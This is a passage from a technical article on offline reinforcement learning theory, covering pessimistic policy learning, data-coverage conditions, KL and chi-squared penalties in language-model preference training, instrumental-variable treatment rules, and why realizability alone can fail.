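replaces any negative result with zero, and takes the action with the highest Q_h in each state. The penalty b_h(s, a) shrinks as the number of records for that pair grows.

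Of the clinic's 1,000 patients, half received A at both visits and half received B at both. Suppose the results were as follows, with margins that hold jointly for these four rates and the two first treatments.

| Condition and treatment at second visit | Patients | Ended up well | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, A | 450 | 90% | 0.82 |
| Mild, B | 250 | 70% | 0.60 |
| Severe, A | 50 | 40% | 0.17 |
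| Severe, B | 250 | 35% | 0.25 |

The success rates are higher for A in all patients, but the lower bounds are higher for A in mild cases and for B in severe ones. For the first visit, the learner uses these lower bounds as the values of the next state. Starting with A leads to a severe second visit 10% of the time, so its score is 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.76, minus a penalty of 0.07 for having only 500 records, which leaves 0.69. Starting with B scores 0.46. The learned plan therefore starts with A and switches to B only if the patient becomes severely ill.

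Using B for severe cases may be a mistake. But if the true success rates are 40% and 35%, the mistake costs 0.05 for a tenth of the patients, or 0.005 overall. The general bound weights uncertainty in the same way:

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ 2 × E_π⋆[b₁ + b₂ + … + b_H].

To see why, suppose each penalty is at least as large as the estimation error for its pair. The calculated score is then a lower bound on J(π̂). If the learner followed π⋆, each step would lower the score below J(π⋆) by at most the penalty plus the estimation error. This sum is at most twice the penalty, which gives the factor of 2. The learner chooses the highest-scoring actions, so its score is at least as high as π⋆'s. The bound averages the penalties over π⋆'s visits alone, so a pair that π⋆ never visits adds nothing to it.

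The size of the penalty affects how much data the method needs. A simple penalty is set as if the value of the next state could vary over its whole possible range. A better one uses the variation estimated from the data, so it can be small even with few records if a treatment leads to several states that are about equally good.

### How much data is enough

For S states and runs of H steps, a version of this method with variance-based penalties needs about

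H³ × S × C⋆/ε²

recorded runs to reach a regret of ε, apart from logarithmic factors. Chen and colleagues present this bound for trajectory data, with rewards between 0 and 1 and transition probabilities that may differ from step to step. It can hold even when the data are far too few to estimate the environment. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the transition probabilities for one step alone comprise 10 million numbers, but the learner needs good estimates only where the best policy goes.

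No method can do substantially better in the worst case. For discounted rewards, where 1/(1−γ) takes the place of the horizon and γ is the discount factor, Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound of

constant × S × C⋆/((1−γ)³ × ε²)

single-step records, which matches what the pessimistic method needs up to logarithmic factors. With fewer records, every method has at least a one-in-four chance of missing the target on some problem in a certain family.

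In these problems, all but one of the states pay a reward of 1 per step and offer two actions, one of which makes staying in the state slightly more likely. The better action varies from state to state in a pattern the learner doesn't know. Most of the data come from the remaining state and give no information about this pattern. The learner has to find the better action in most of the other states, each of which supplies only about 1/(S × C⋆) of the records. The amount of data needed therefore depends on how well the data cover the best policy, whether or not the learning method uses pessimism.

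Other published requirements depend on the method. A simpler algorithm, which goes through the data once without estimating transition probabilities, is guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy with about H⁵SC⋆/ε² runs. The extra factor of H² comes from the algorithm and its penalty, since the other method doesn't need it.

Learning can ignore badly covered policies, but it may need more data about a good policy than evaluation needs about its target policy. Fitted Q evaluation has a mean squared error of about H²K/n, where K is a coverage ratio like C⋆, so estimating one policy's value to within ε takes about H²K/ε² runs. If K and C⋆ are similar, the rates above imply that learning takes roughly H × S times as many runs in the worst case. H × S is the number of combinations of step and state, and a learner may have to find the right action in each one, whereas a target policy already specifies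 them all.

### Value functions consistent with the data

When there are too many states to count visits to each, a learner can base its pessimism on a set of value functions. Chen and colleagues cite Xie and colleagues (2021), among others, for the idea of searching for the least favourable explanation that is still consistent with the data. In the version that Jiang and Xie analyse, the learner does the following:

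1. For each policy π, it keeps every candidate value function whose one-step errors on the data are small enough to be due to chance.
2. It sets L(π) to the lowest value that any of these functions gives π.
3. It chooses the policy with the highest L(π).

If the candidates include π's true value function, that function survives the first step with high probability, so L(π) is a valid lower bound. The bound is also reasonably tight for a well-covered policy. Every surviving function has small one-step errors on the data. By the telescoping identity, the value it gives π differs from the truth by at most about H × √C_π times the root mean square of those errors. The learner never has to calculate C_π. If the data barely cover where π goes, functions with very different predictions survive, and L(π) falls.

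The resulting guarantee resembles the one for estimating every policy's value, but it uses the comparison policy's coverage ratio instead of the largest ratio. It also requires Bellman completeness only for the comparison policy. For other policies, the candidate value functions only need to include the true one, because the lower bounds on those policies' values must be valid but need not be tight.

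Searching through every policy is usually impractical, so Xie and colleagues proposed an iterative method. It starts with a policy that chooses actions at random. Each round, it finds the surviving value function that gives the current policy the lowest value, then shifts probability towards the actions to which that function gives high values. After many rounds, the method returns a policy that follows one of the intermediate policies, chosen at random at the start of each run. If the value functions are linear in known features, finding the function needed in each round is a convex problem that standard software can solve.

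### Competing with any covered policy

Nothing in the two-line proof requires the comparison policy to be the best one. The same argument works for every candidate π, so

J(π̂) ≥ max over π of [J(π) − error(C_π)],

where error(C_π) is the error bound for a policy with that coverage ratio. The learned policy does nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover adequately, whether or not they cover the optimal one. It may also do better than a slightly superior policy with much worse coverage.

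Even if C is the best action and the website has never shown it, the regret of choosing A is close to zero against the best action the site has tried. The behaviour policy itself has a coverage ratio of 1. If it is among the candidates, the learned policy is therefore unlikely to be much worse than current practice, given enough data. (Whether the winning lower bound is precise enough to serve as a check on the policy is a separate question.)

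The same reasoning applies to individualised decision rules, such as rules that choose a treatment based on a patient's characteristics. Researchers have often assumed uniform overlap, meaning that every kind of patient had at least some minimum probability of receiving each treatment. Jin, Ren, Yang and Wang (2025), whose work Chen and colleagues cite as an application of pessimism, showed that overlap for the treatments a good rule would assign can be enough. Suppose doctors never gave a blood thinner to patients with a bleeding disorder. Uniform overlap then fails, but this doesn't matter if a good rule wouldn't give those patients the drug either.

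### Penalties for leaving the behaviour policy

A learner can also stay within the data by paying a penalty for departing from the behaviour policy. Developers of language models do this when they train a model on people's preferences. The prompt is the state and the whole response is the action, so there is only one decision. A reference model, π_ref, writes two responses to each prompt, and a person chooses the better one. The developers fit a reward model to these choices and then train a policy to maximise

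average estimated reward − β × KL(π, π_ref).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in this formula is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over responses sampled from π, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular method that uses the same penalty but trains the policy without a separate reward model.

Such training can fail in the same way as choosing C after five visits. If the reward model overrates responses that are rare in the data, the policy learns to produce them, and its true quality falls while its estimated reward rises. Researchers call this overoptimization. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent it.

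The weakness comes from the logarithm in the KL divergence, which can keep the divergence small even when π/π_ref is very large. Suppose a policy π gives half its probability to a response that the reference model writes once in a million times, and otherwise behaves like the reference model. Its KL divergence is only about 6.2, but the ratio π/π_ref averages about 250,000 over the responses it writes. By the same inequality as in fitted Q evaluation, the reward model's average error over π's responses is at most the square root of the product of this average ratio and the mean squared error on the data.

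This average ratio equals the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, another measure of distance, up to a constant, so Huang and colleagues add that divergence to the penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the KL penalty alone lets the best policy under the formula make a response up to e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as likely as under the reference model. Adding the χ² term lowers this limit to roughly 1 + 1/β = 21.

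Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four possible responses, numbered 0 to 3. For 1,000 comparisons, the reference model produces response 0 half of the time, responses 1 and 2 once in 2,000 times each, and response 3 otherwise. Response 0 has a reward of 0.5, one of responses 1 and 2 has a reward of 1, and the other two responses have a reward of 0. There is about a 14% chance that the data contain neither response 1 nor response 2, so a reward model can easily score the wrong one higher.

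Suppose response 1 is good but the reward model favours response 2. At β = 0.072, the policy trained with the KL penalty writes the worthless response 2 half of the time. With the χ² penalty added, Huang and colleagues' formula gives response 2 a probability of about 0.4% and response 0 about 99%. A larger β would also help the KL-trained policy here, but it holds the policy closer to the reference model even where the data are good. Huang and colleagues also construct a harder problem in which no β gives a good compromise with the KL penalty.

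Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO by adding the ratio π/π_ref to its logarithm. Its regret against any policy depends on that policy's own average ratio, so single-policy coverage is enough. But the best β depends on this unknown ratio, and Huang and colleagues don't know how to choose β from the data. If the developer sets β without knowing the ratio, the error bound grows in proportion to the ratio instead of its square root.

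The later *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) restricts training to policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model, but still has to assume that the data cover all of them, because limiting the KL divergence does not bound the ratio.

Some newer theorems appear more favourable to the KL penalty. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that single-policy coverage is both necessary and sufficient with KL regularization, and that the data required grow like 1/ε instead of 1/ε². *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) proves a similar rate for the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction. But both papers include the penalty in the score, so staying near the reference model improves a policy's score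 by definition. Their algorithms also use pessimism. The results therefore don't show that the KL penalty alone is enough to obtain a high reward.

Coverage may not explain all of the problems with training on fixed data in practice. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) cites experiments by Tang and colleagues in which training on fixed preference data degraded models more than training with new responses did. Differences in data coverage and quality could not convincingly explain the gap. The paper hypothesizes that the penalty works poorly when training applies it only to responses from the fixed data.

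Single-policy coverage isn't always sufficient. The guarantee for χPO assumes that every response has a score and that people tend to prefer the response with the higher score. Real preferences can be circular, with X preferred to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. No set of scores can represent circular preferences, so a natural goal is a policy that no other policy beats on average. Huang and colleagues prove that data covering one such policy are not enough to find it. Whether a policy meets this goal depends on how it compares with other policies, so the data must contain information about those policies too.

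## Can a policy be near-optimal when its value cannot be checked?

A policy can be near-optimal even when its value cannot be checked. Suppose a website's operator can choose between an old action and a new one, with rewards between 0 and 1. The operator has used the old action so often that they know its average reward exactly, but they have never tried the new one.

If the old action always earns 0, the new action can't be worse, so choosing it is optimal in every environment that fits the data and has zero regret. But its value could be anything from 0 to 1, and more data on the old action would not narrow that range.

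Now suppose the old action earns 0.5 on average. If the site keeps it, the site knows exactly what it will earn on average, but not whether the new action would earn twice as much. Keeping the old action has a regret of 0.5 if the new one would earn 1, and switching has a regret of 0.5 if the new one would earn 0. Choosing between them with a fair coin toss has an expected regret of 0.25 in both cases.

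No rule can guarantee less than 0.25. To see why, let m be the old action's average reward and p the probability of choosing the new action. The regret is (1 − p)(1 − m) if the new action earns 1, and p × m if it earns 0. The log looks the same in both cases, so a rule has to use the same p. If we average the two regrets with weights m and 1 − m, p drops out:

m × (1 − p)(1 − m) + (1 − m) × p × m = m(1 − m).

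The larger regret is at least this average, so every rule has a worst-case regret of at least m(1 − m). Setting p = 1 − m achieves this bound.

| Old action's average reward | Largest regret if the site keeps it | Largest regret if the site switches | Largest regret with the best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
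| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Single-policy coverage is necessary in the worst case, such as the row for 0.5, but not in every case. In the top row, if the new action earns anything above 0, it is the only optimal policy and its coverage ratio is infinite, yet the site can still find it. This is consistent with the lower bound that Chen and colleagues prove, by which every method fails on at least one problem in a certain family. Yin and colleagues call single-policy coverage arguably the weakest assumption needed for accurately learning the optimal value. That wording fits the example, because the site can learn the optimal action but not the optimal value.

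A pessimistic learner could miss this opportunity. When the old action earns 0, both actions have a lower bound of 0, so the learner may keep the old one. When the old action earns 0.1, the learner keeps it and its regret could be as high as 0.9, whereas switching would limit the regret to 0.1.

### Near-optimal, and known to be near-optimal

Someone who calls a learned policy good may be making any of three claims, and each needs something different.

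| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The policy is near-optimal | A suitable learning method and data that cover an optimal policy |
| We know the policy's value | Data that cover the policy itself |
| We know that the policy is near-optimal | A limit on how much better any alternative could be |

The theorems about pessimism support the claim that a policy is near-optimal, and they hold whether or not anybody can tell that the data cover an optimal policy. Knowing that a policy is near-optimal takes more. One way is to find an upper bound U(π) on the value of every candidate and a lower bound L(π̂) on the value of the chosen policy. If all these bounds hold, then

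J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ max over π of U(π) − L(π̂).

In the website example with actions A, B and C, the confidence intervals bounded A's regret at 0.35 in this way. The upper bound on an alternative's value can come from data on that alternative or from a known maximum reward. For example, if the old action earns the maximum reward of 1, the site needs no data on the other actions.

But separate bounds on each value can be far too cautious. When the old action earns 0, the new action's value lies between 0 and 1, so the formula gives a regret bound of 1 even though the actual regret is 0. Bounding the difference between two policies directly is better because some of the uncertainty may cancel. Suppose two treatment plans give the same untried drug to the 90% of patients who are mildly ill and differ only for the other 10%. Each plan's success rate is uncertain by at least 0.9, but the two rates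 can differ by at most 0.1.

A learning method can also optimise such a comparison directly. Jiang and Xie describe a method by Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023) that chooses the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over a reference policy, such as current practice, across all environments consistent with the data. Choosing the reference policy itself would give an improvement of zero, so the learned policy is never worse than the reference if the true environment is among those considered. This doesn't show that the learned policy is close to the best one.

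### How close a pessimistic score is to the true value

Whenever the data cover an optimal policy, the score a pessimistic method gives its learned policy is a reasonable estimate of that policy's value.

Suppose L(π) ≤ J(π) for every candidate, and the data cover π⋆ well enough that L(π⋆) ≥ J(π⋆) − ε. The learner picks the policy π̂ with the highest L, so

J(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π⋆) ≥ J(π⋆) − ε ≥ J(π̂) − ε.

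The last step holds because no policy is better than π⋆. L(π̂) lies between the two ends of the chain, J(π̂) and J(π̂) − ε, so the score is at most ε below the learned policy's true value, where ε is the same error bound that limits the regret. The score is also at most ε below the value of the best policy.

Learning and evaluation need different data when the policy to be evaluated is one that someone else has chosen, such as a plan that a doctor proposes. But if the data are good enough for a pessimistic learner to guarantee low regret, they are also good enough to estimate the value of the policy it returns with the same precision.

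The learned plan for the two-visit clinic starts with treatment A, switches to B for severely ill patients, and has a score of 0.69. If the observed success rates are the true ones, the plan's value is 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.845, which is about 0.15 above the score. The best plan gives A throughout and has a value of 0.85. The best plan's penalties average 0.165 per patient, and the general bound is twice that, so ε is 0.33. The score is well within the bound, but it isn't very precise. The average success rate in the clinic's records is also 0.69, so the score alone barely supports replacing current practice, even though the observed rates suggest an improvement of about 0.16.

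The argument doesn't require the data to cover the learned policy. Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients have a disease for which the usual treatment always fails, and nobody has tried the alternative. Both treatments have a lower bound of 0 for these patients, so a pessimistic learner might pick the untried one, which would give the learned policy an infinite coverage ratio. But if the usual treatment is optimal, the untried one must fail too, so counting it as 0 in the score is correct. If the untried treatment works, the usual one isn't optimal, and the score could be up to 0.1 too low.

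### Why the score is not an independent check

The hospital cannot tell from its records which of these cases it is in. The original website has the same problem: it has never shown action C, so its log looks the same whether C is bad or perfect. If a statistical test correctly reports coverage of the best policy 95% of the time when C is bad, it will also report coverage 95% of the time when C is perfect.

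Confidence that the data cover a good policy has to come from elsewhere, for example from having tried every action often enough in every relevant situation, or from a judgement that experienced doctors have already found the best available treatments. Without such knowledge, the analyst can't calculate ε either, because it depends on how well the data cover a policy that nobody has identified.

If the lower bounds are valid but the data don't cover an optimal policy, the learned policy may be far from optimal and its score may be far below its true value. The score still can't exceed that value, because L(π̂) ≤ J(π̂) holds whether or not the data cover an optimal policy. Someone who only needs to know that the policy's value is at least a certain amount can therefore use the score without assuming such coverage.

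Invalid lower bounds are more dangerous. If the clinic's records leave out something relevant about a patient's condition, the learner may choose the wrong plan and score it too high. Both errors have the same cause, so a high score is no evidence against either. An independent check would need evidence that holds even if the records are incomplete, such as results from patients who switched from A to B.

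### Why choosing takes less than measuring

To choose an action, we only need to know which one has the highest average reward. If we know that A earns 0.70 on average and C has an observed average of 0.40, then 21 observations of C are enough to rule it out at 95% confidence. They only place C's mean within 0.30 of its observed average, but that is enough to keep it below A's. Measuring C's mean to within 0.045 would take about 900 observations.

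When decisions are made in sequence, the ranking depends on total future rewards, so a learner also has to compare the states that different actions lead to. If every treatment for severely ill patients became 20 percentage points more successful, the best treatment for those patients would stay the same, but starting with B would become relatively more attractive because it leads to severe illness more often.

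### Small errors rarely change the choice

Suppose the true average rewards of two actions differ by 0.10, and the log contains 1,000 observations of each. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the worse action has the higher observed average is at most e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. The expected regret of choosing the action with the higher observed average is then below 0.000005, although the 95% margin for either action's mean is still 0.043. With 2,000 observations of each, the bound on the regret falls by a factor of 22,000, while the margin shrinks to 0.030.

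With many states, the gap in value between the best action and the next best varies, and some gaps may be tiny. Suppose each state has two actions, the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every estimated value is within 0.05 of the truth. The learner can then choose the wrong action only in states where the gap is at most 0.10. These make up a tenth of all states and have an average gap of 0.05, so the regret is at most 0.005. With 100 times as much data, the errors typically shrink to 0.005, and the regret is at most 0.00005. The bound on the regret therefore falls by a factor of 100 when the value error falls by a factor of 10.

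Hu, Kallus and Uehara (2021), in *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this for sequences of decisions. They assume that, for every policy the learner might return, the share of visits to states with a positive gap of at most δ is no more than

(δ/δ₀)^α,

where δ₀ and α are constants that describe the problem. A larger α means that close calls are rarer. If each estimated value has an error of about a, the regret is then at most a constant times a^(1+α). In the example with evenly spread gaps, α is 1. Hu and colleagues show that α is also 1 when the optimal value function is linear in suitable features and no policy's visits are too concentrated. With finitely many states there is a smallest positive gap, and the regret shrinks exponentially.

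They also simulated a problem with continuous states, using fitted Q iteration on 64 to 512 recorded steps. Doubling the data nearly halved the regret, whereas at the usual 1/√n rate it would have fallen by only 29%.

The proof of these faster rates requires an accurate value estimate for every state and action, so the rates do not show that learning can succeed with worse coverage. To get such estimates from linear fitted Q iteration, Hu and colleagues assume Bellman completeness and data that cover every direction of the features. With finitely many states, this means that every state-action pair must appear in the data, which is much more than single-policy coverage requires. If the smallest gap is tiny, the exponential rate takes effect only with a very large dataset, and the worst-case rate over all possible problems is still 1/√n.

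Hu and colleagues add that their result doesn't give a fast rate for evaluation. Knowing that one action is clearly better than another doesn't reduce the noise in either action's average reward.

### Learning on a different population

A treatment that is best for a certain kind of patient remains best whether such patients make up 1% or 50% of the population. Kallus (2019), in *More Efficient Policy Learning via Optimal Retargeting*, uses this fact to deal with records in which some kinds of patients nearly always received the same treatment. The method gives each kind of patient, x, a weight w(x) above zero and finds the policy with the highest weighted value,

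average of w(x) × r(x, π),

where r(x, π) is the average result of the policy's treatment for patients of kind x. If the candidates include a policy that chooses the best treatment for every kind of patient, that policy has the highest weighted value whatever the weights are. The analyst can therefore choose weights that make the comparison between policies as precise as possible.

When two treatments have equally noisy results, the best weight for each kind of patient is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that such a patient received the first treatment. Suppose half of the patients had a 50% chance of receiving a drug and the other half had a 99% chance. Each patient in the 99% group gets about 1/25 the weight of a patient in the 50% group. By Kallus's formula, these weights reduce the variance from noisy results by a factor of nearly 7 for the policy that is hardest to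 estimate.

The weighted value no longer estimates what the policy would achieve. If a policy would cure 80% of the 50% group and 40% of the 99% group, its value is 0.60, but its weighted value is 0.78. To estimate how many patients the policy would cure, an evaluator has to count each group in its real proportion, including the group with few informative comparisons.

Reweighting can also select the wrong policy if the candidate policies are too limited. Suppose the hospital must give the drug to everyone or to nobody, and the drug raises the cure rate by 0.10 in the 50% group and lowers it by 0.30 in the 99% group. Treating everyone would reduce the overall cure rate by 0.10, but the weighted estimate is an increase of 0.08. Kallus argues that reweighting is still generally worthwhile, because the patients a policy will treat usually differ somewhat from those in the data anyway. In simulations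 with such limited candidates, reweighting reduced regret in moderately large samples, but an unweighted doubly robust method did slightly better in the largest samples.

Kallus also tested the method on an experiment that offered different kinds of job counselling to 43,977 unemployed people in France. The training data came from a random fifth of them, with some records removed to make the treatment probabilities uneven. Reweighting increased the average value of the learned policies by 27% for an importance-weighting method and by 70% for a doubly robust one, but made no difference for a method that relied only on a model of the results. Kallus measured these values on the remaining participants, without the new weights, using the experiment's known assignment probabilities, so the evaluation had information that the learning methods lacked.

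The error bounds for reweighting still assume that every kind of patient had at least some minimum chance of receiving each treatment, and that the records include everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the result. So reweighting helps when there are few comparisons for some patients, but not when there are none. How much it reduces regret in the original population is an open question in general.

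### Finding the best treatment when the records omit something

Doctors may choose treatments partly based on something the records omit, such as how frail a patient looks. Comparing treated and untreated patients then mixes the effect of the treatment with the effect of frailty. Researchers sometimes get around this with an instrument, a variable that influences which treatment people receive but has no other connection with the result. Random assignment is an example in trials where some participants don't take their assigned treatment.

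Cui and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2019) prove in *A semiparametric instrumental variable approach to optimal treatment regimes under endogeneity* that, with an instrument, finding the best rule can require weaker assumptions than finding its value. Suppose a group of patients look identical in the records, but half are robust and half are frail. A randomly sent letter encourages some of them to take a drug. The letter raises the share who take the drug by 60 percentage points among robust patients and by 20 among frail ones. The formula Cui and Tchetgen Tchetgen use for a rule's value then gives robust patients three times as much weight as frail ones, because robust patients respond three times as strongly to the letter.

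| Recovery rate | Robust | Frail | True average | Instrument formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes the drug | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Everybody takes the drug | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Difference | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Both values are wrong by 0.10, but the difference between them is right, so the decision to give the drug is also right. Cui and Tchetgen Tchetgen assume that the instrument affects treatment equally for all hidden types of patient to get the right values. They can find the best rule by assuming only that, among patients with the same records, the instrument's effect on treatment is uncorrelated with the treatment's effect on the result. In the table, these two effects are uncorrelated because the drug helps both types equally.

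In one of their simulations with a hidden factor, two standard methods chose the right treatment for 42% and 43% of the test subjects, compared with 83% and 84% for the two methods that used an instrument. They also applied the methods to US census data to recommend which mothers of two could have a third child without leaving paid work, using whether the first two children were of the same sex as the instrument. They scored the learned rules with the value formula. If only the weaker assumption holds, they can use these scores to tell which rule is better, but not how many mothers would work under it. The scores differed little between rules compared with how much they varied between random samples.

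Cui and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020) point out in a later note, *On a necessary and sufficient identification condition of optimal treatment regimes*, that a decision requires only the sign of the treatment effect, not its size. Suppose the drug raises the recovery rate by 0.30 for robust patients and by 0.10 for frail ones. The true average effect is 0.20. The instrument gives an estimate of 0.25, which still leads to the right choice because it is also positive.

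But suppose the drug raises the recovery rate by 0.10 for robust patients and lowers it by 0.20 for frail ones. The average effect is then −0.05, but the estimate from the instrument is +0.025, which leads to the wrong recommendation. According to Cui and Tchetgen Tchetgen, the estimate has the right sign exactly when two quantities have the same sign. The first is the average, over the hidden types, of the drug's effect times the instrument's effect on treatment. The second is the product of the two average effects. The analyst can't observe the types, so has to assume this condition holds. Without that assumption, the analyst can still calculate upper and lower limits for the drug's effect, which determine the choice if both are on the same side of zero.

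A trial can even identify the best rule without recording who took the treatment. Suppose being assigned a drug raises the recovery rate of a certain kind of patient by 0.08. If 80% of these patients take the drug only when assigned it and nobody does the opposite of what they are told, the drug's effect on those who comply is 0.10. If only 40% comply, the effect is 0.20. Either way, the drug helps those who comply, so the best choice for them is the same. Cui and Tchetgen Tchetgen prove this for rules based on any recorded characteristics. But they assume throughout that every kind of patient had some chance of receiving each treatment, so an instrument can't identify the best rule if that rule depends on a treatment nobody received.

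## What more must be assumed when there are too many states to count?

In the two-visit clinic, every patient was either mildly or severely ill, so an analyst could average the results for each condition. Real records are far more detailed. Forty yes-or-no facts about a patient allow 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, different states, so almost every patient in a dataset would be in a different state, leaving the analyst almost no identical cases to average. A requirement such as H³ × S × C⋆/ε² runs, which grows with the number of states S, can't realistically be met.

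The usual remedy is to choose a set F of candidate value functions in advance and use the data to pick one. F might contain all linear functions of the recorded facts, or all functions that a certain neural network can represent. Such functions generalize what the data show about one patient to similar patients. Ideally, the amount of data required would depend on ln|F|, as it does when training a classifier, rather than on S, but achieving this for policies requires stronger assumptions.

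### Realizability and completeness

F satisfies realizability if it contains the true value function. For evaluation this means the target policy's value function, and for learning it usually means the optimal policy's. Bellman completeness concerns the recursion behind fitted Q evaluation. For a target policy π, one step of the recursion turns a function f into

(T f)(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[f(s′, π)].

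For learning, T uses the highest value that f gives any action in s′ instead of f(s′, π). F is complete if T f is in F for every f in F.

Suppose a process has two states and no choices, and each reward counts for 0.95 times as much as it would have one step earlier. State 1 pays −0.9 and leads to state 2, which pays 0.1 and leads back to itself. State 2 is then worth 0.1/(1 − 0.95) = 2, and state 1 is worth −0.9 + 0.95 × 2 = 1. Let F contain every function that makes state 2 worth exactly twice as much as state 1, so each candidate has the form (w, 2w). F contains the true values (1, 2), so realizability holds. But one step of the recursion turns (w, 2w) into

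(−0.9 + 1.9w, 0.1 + 1.9w),

and the second number is twice the first only if w = 1. F is therefore not complete.

Enlarging F can make this worse. The set containing only the true values, (1, 2), is complete because the recursion leaves them unchanged. Adding (0, 0) destroys completeness because the recursion turns it into (−0.9, 0.1), which is not in the set. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe completeness as undesirable because a rich set of functions may violate it severely, whereas adding functions never harms realizability.

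### How fitted Q evaluation can diverge

With discounted rewards, fitted Q evaluation starts from any candidate, calculates r + 0.95 × f(s′) for every record, fits a new candidate to the results by least squares, and repeats. Suppose the analyst has unlimited data, half from each state, and starts from w = 0. The results to fit are −0.9 and 0.1, and the best fit is

w = (1 × (−0.9) + 2 × 0.1)/(1² + 2²) = −0.14.

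The next round gives −0.30. Every round multiplies the distance from the correct answer, w = 1, by 1.14. After 20 rounds the estimated value of state 1 is about −12.7, and after 50 rounds it is about −700.

The calculation fails because F doesn't contain the function that each regression is meant to fit, and the closest candidate in F is further from the truth than the previous one. Poor coverage isn't the cause. A run that starts in state 1 makes 5% of its discounted visits there and 95% in state 2, so the coverage ratio is only 1.9. More data wouldn't help, because the calculation already uses exact averages. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, cite examples of divergence published in the 1990s by Gordon and by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy.

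Another method, LSTDQ, can succeed on the same data. It solves for a candidate that the regression would return unchanged. Here that means solving w = −0.14 + 1.14w, which gives w = 1. So the divergence of fitted Q evaluation doesn't prove that the data are inadequate. A proof would have to cover every possible method.

### Why the true function can have the larger error

An analyst might instead choose the candidate with the smallest squared one-step error, (f(s, a) − r − f(s′, π))², averaged over the records. For a given state and action, the expected value of this quantity is

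e(s, a)² + variance of [r + f(s′, π)],

where e is the one-step error from the telescoping identity. The true function has e = 0, but it may still have a large variance if the next state is unpredictable. A wrong function that varies less from state to state can then have a smaller total.

If each state appeared many times, the analyst could remove the variance by averaging over the next states before squaring the error. Under completeness, F contains T f, so the analyst can instead look for the function g in F that best predicts r + f(s′, π). The squared error of the best g is approximately the variance alone, and subtracting it from the squared error of f leaves an estimate of e². When every action has a predictable result, the next state adds no variance, and Foster and colleagues note that realizability and all-policy coverage are then enough.

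### Data on states that no policy can reach

Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that realizability and all-policy coverage are not enough in general, and Foster and colleagues proved it. Their theorem covers both learning and evaluation when the data consist of separate single steps. It holds even if every policy's coverage ratio is at most 16 and F contains only two functions, with every policy's value function among them.

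In a three-step version of the problem, the learner first chooses between a safe action, which leads to a reward of 3/8, and a risky one, which leads to an intermediate state. There are a huge number of intermediate states, but the risky action leads only to those that are "planted". A planted state leads to final state X or Y, and an unplanted one leads to Z or Y. X always gives a reward of 1, and Y gives 0. The rest depends on which of two worlds the learner is in.

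| | Low world | High world |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a planted state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unplanted state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward at Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of every intermediate state | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The safe action is better in the low world and the risky one in the high world. Choosing wrongly costs 1/8.

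The data contain planted and unplanted states in their natural proportions, but no rewards from Z. In both worlds, 1/8 of the intermediate states in the records lead to X, 3/8 to Z and 1/2 to Y. The value functions don't help identify the planted states, because all intermediate states in a world have the same value. Choosing the candidate with the smaller squared one-step error doesn't help either, because the average squared error on the intermediate states is about 0.10 for the low-world function and 0.25 for the high-world function, whichever world the data come from.

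The worlds differ in what happens when the same intermediate state appears more than once, but with enough states a repeat almost never occurs. Foster and colleagues prove that every method needs at least a constant times S^(1/3) records for a problem with S states. By their bound, with 1,000 records from a problem with eight trillion states, every method has an expected regret of at least 1/32 in some version of the problem.

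The unplanted states cause the difficulty, although no policy can reach them. If the data left them out, the share of intermediate states leading to X would be 1/4 or 1/2, and a few dozen records would be enough to tell the worlds apart. Foster and colleagues call the inclusion of these unreachable states over-coverage. The coverage ratio doesn't detect it, because it only measures whether the data contain enough of what policies visit. Xie and Jiang showed in 2021 that realizability is sufficient under the stronger condition that the data cover every state that can follow any state and action. The data would then include Z, whose reward would immediately identify the world.

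The result for evaluation follows from the one for learning. The policy that takes the risky action has value 1/4 or 1/2. If an analyst could estimate that value to within less than 1/8, a learner could compare the estimate with 3/8 and choose correctly. No learner can do this, so an analyst can't estimate the value that accurately.

Completeness fails in this problem. In the high world, one step of the recursion turns the low-world function into one that is 1/2 on planted states and 1/6 on unplanted ones. A complete F would need a separate function for every group of states that could be planted. The number of these groups grows exponentially with S, so ln|F| would be roughly proportional to S and the usual guarantees would be too weak to be useful.

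Foster and colleagues built a second version, in which the data come from running policies, to address the objection that nobody collects data from unreachable states. They replaced Z with further layers of planted and unplanted states, so that Z is reachable but very rare. The amount of data required then grows either with a power of S or exponentially with the coverage ratio or the effective horizon.

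### What whole runs add

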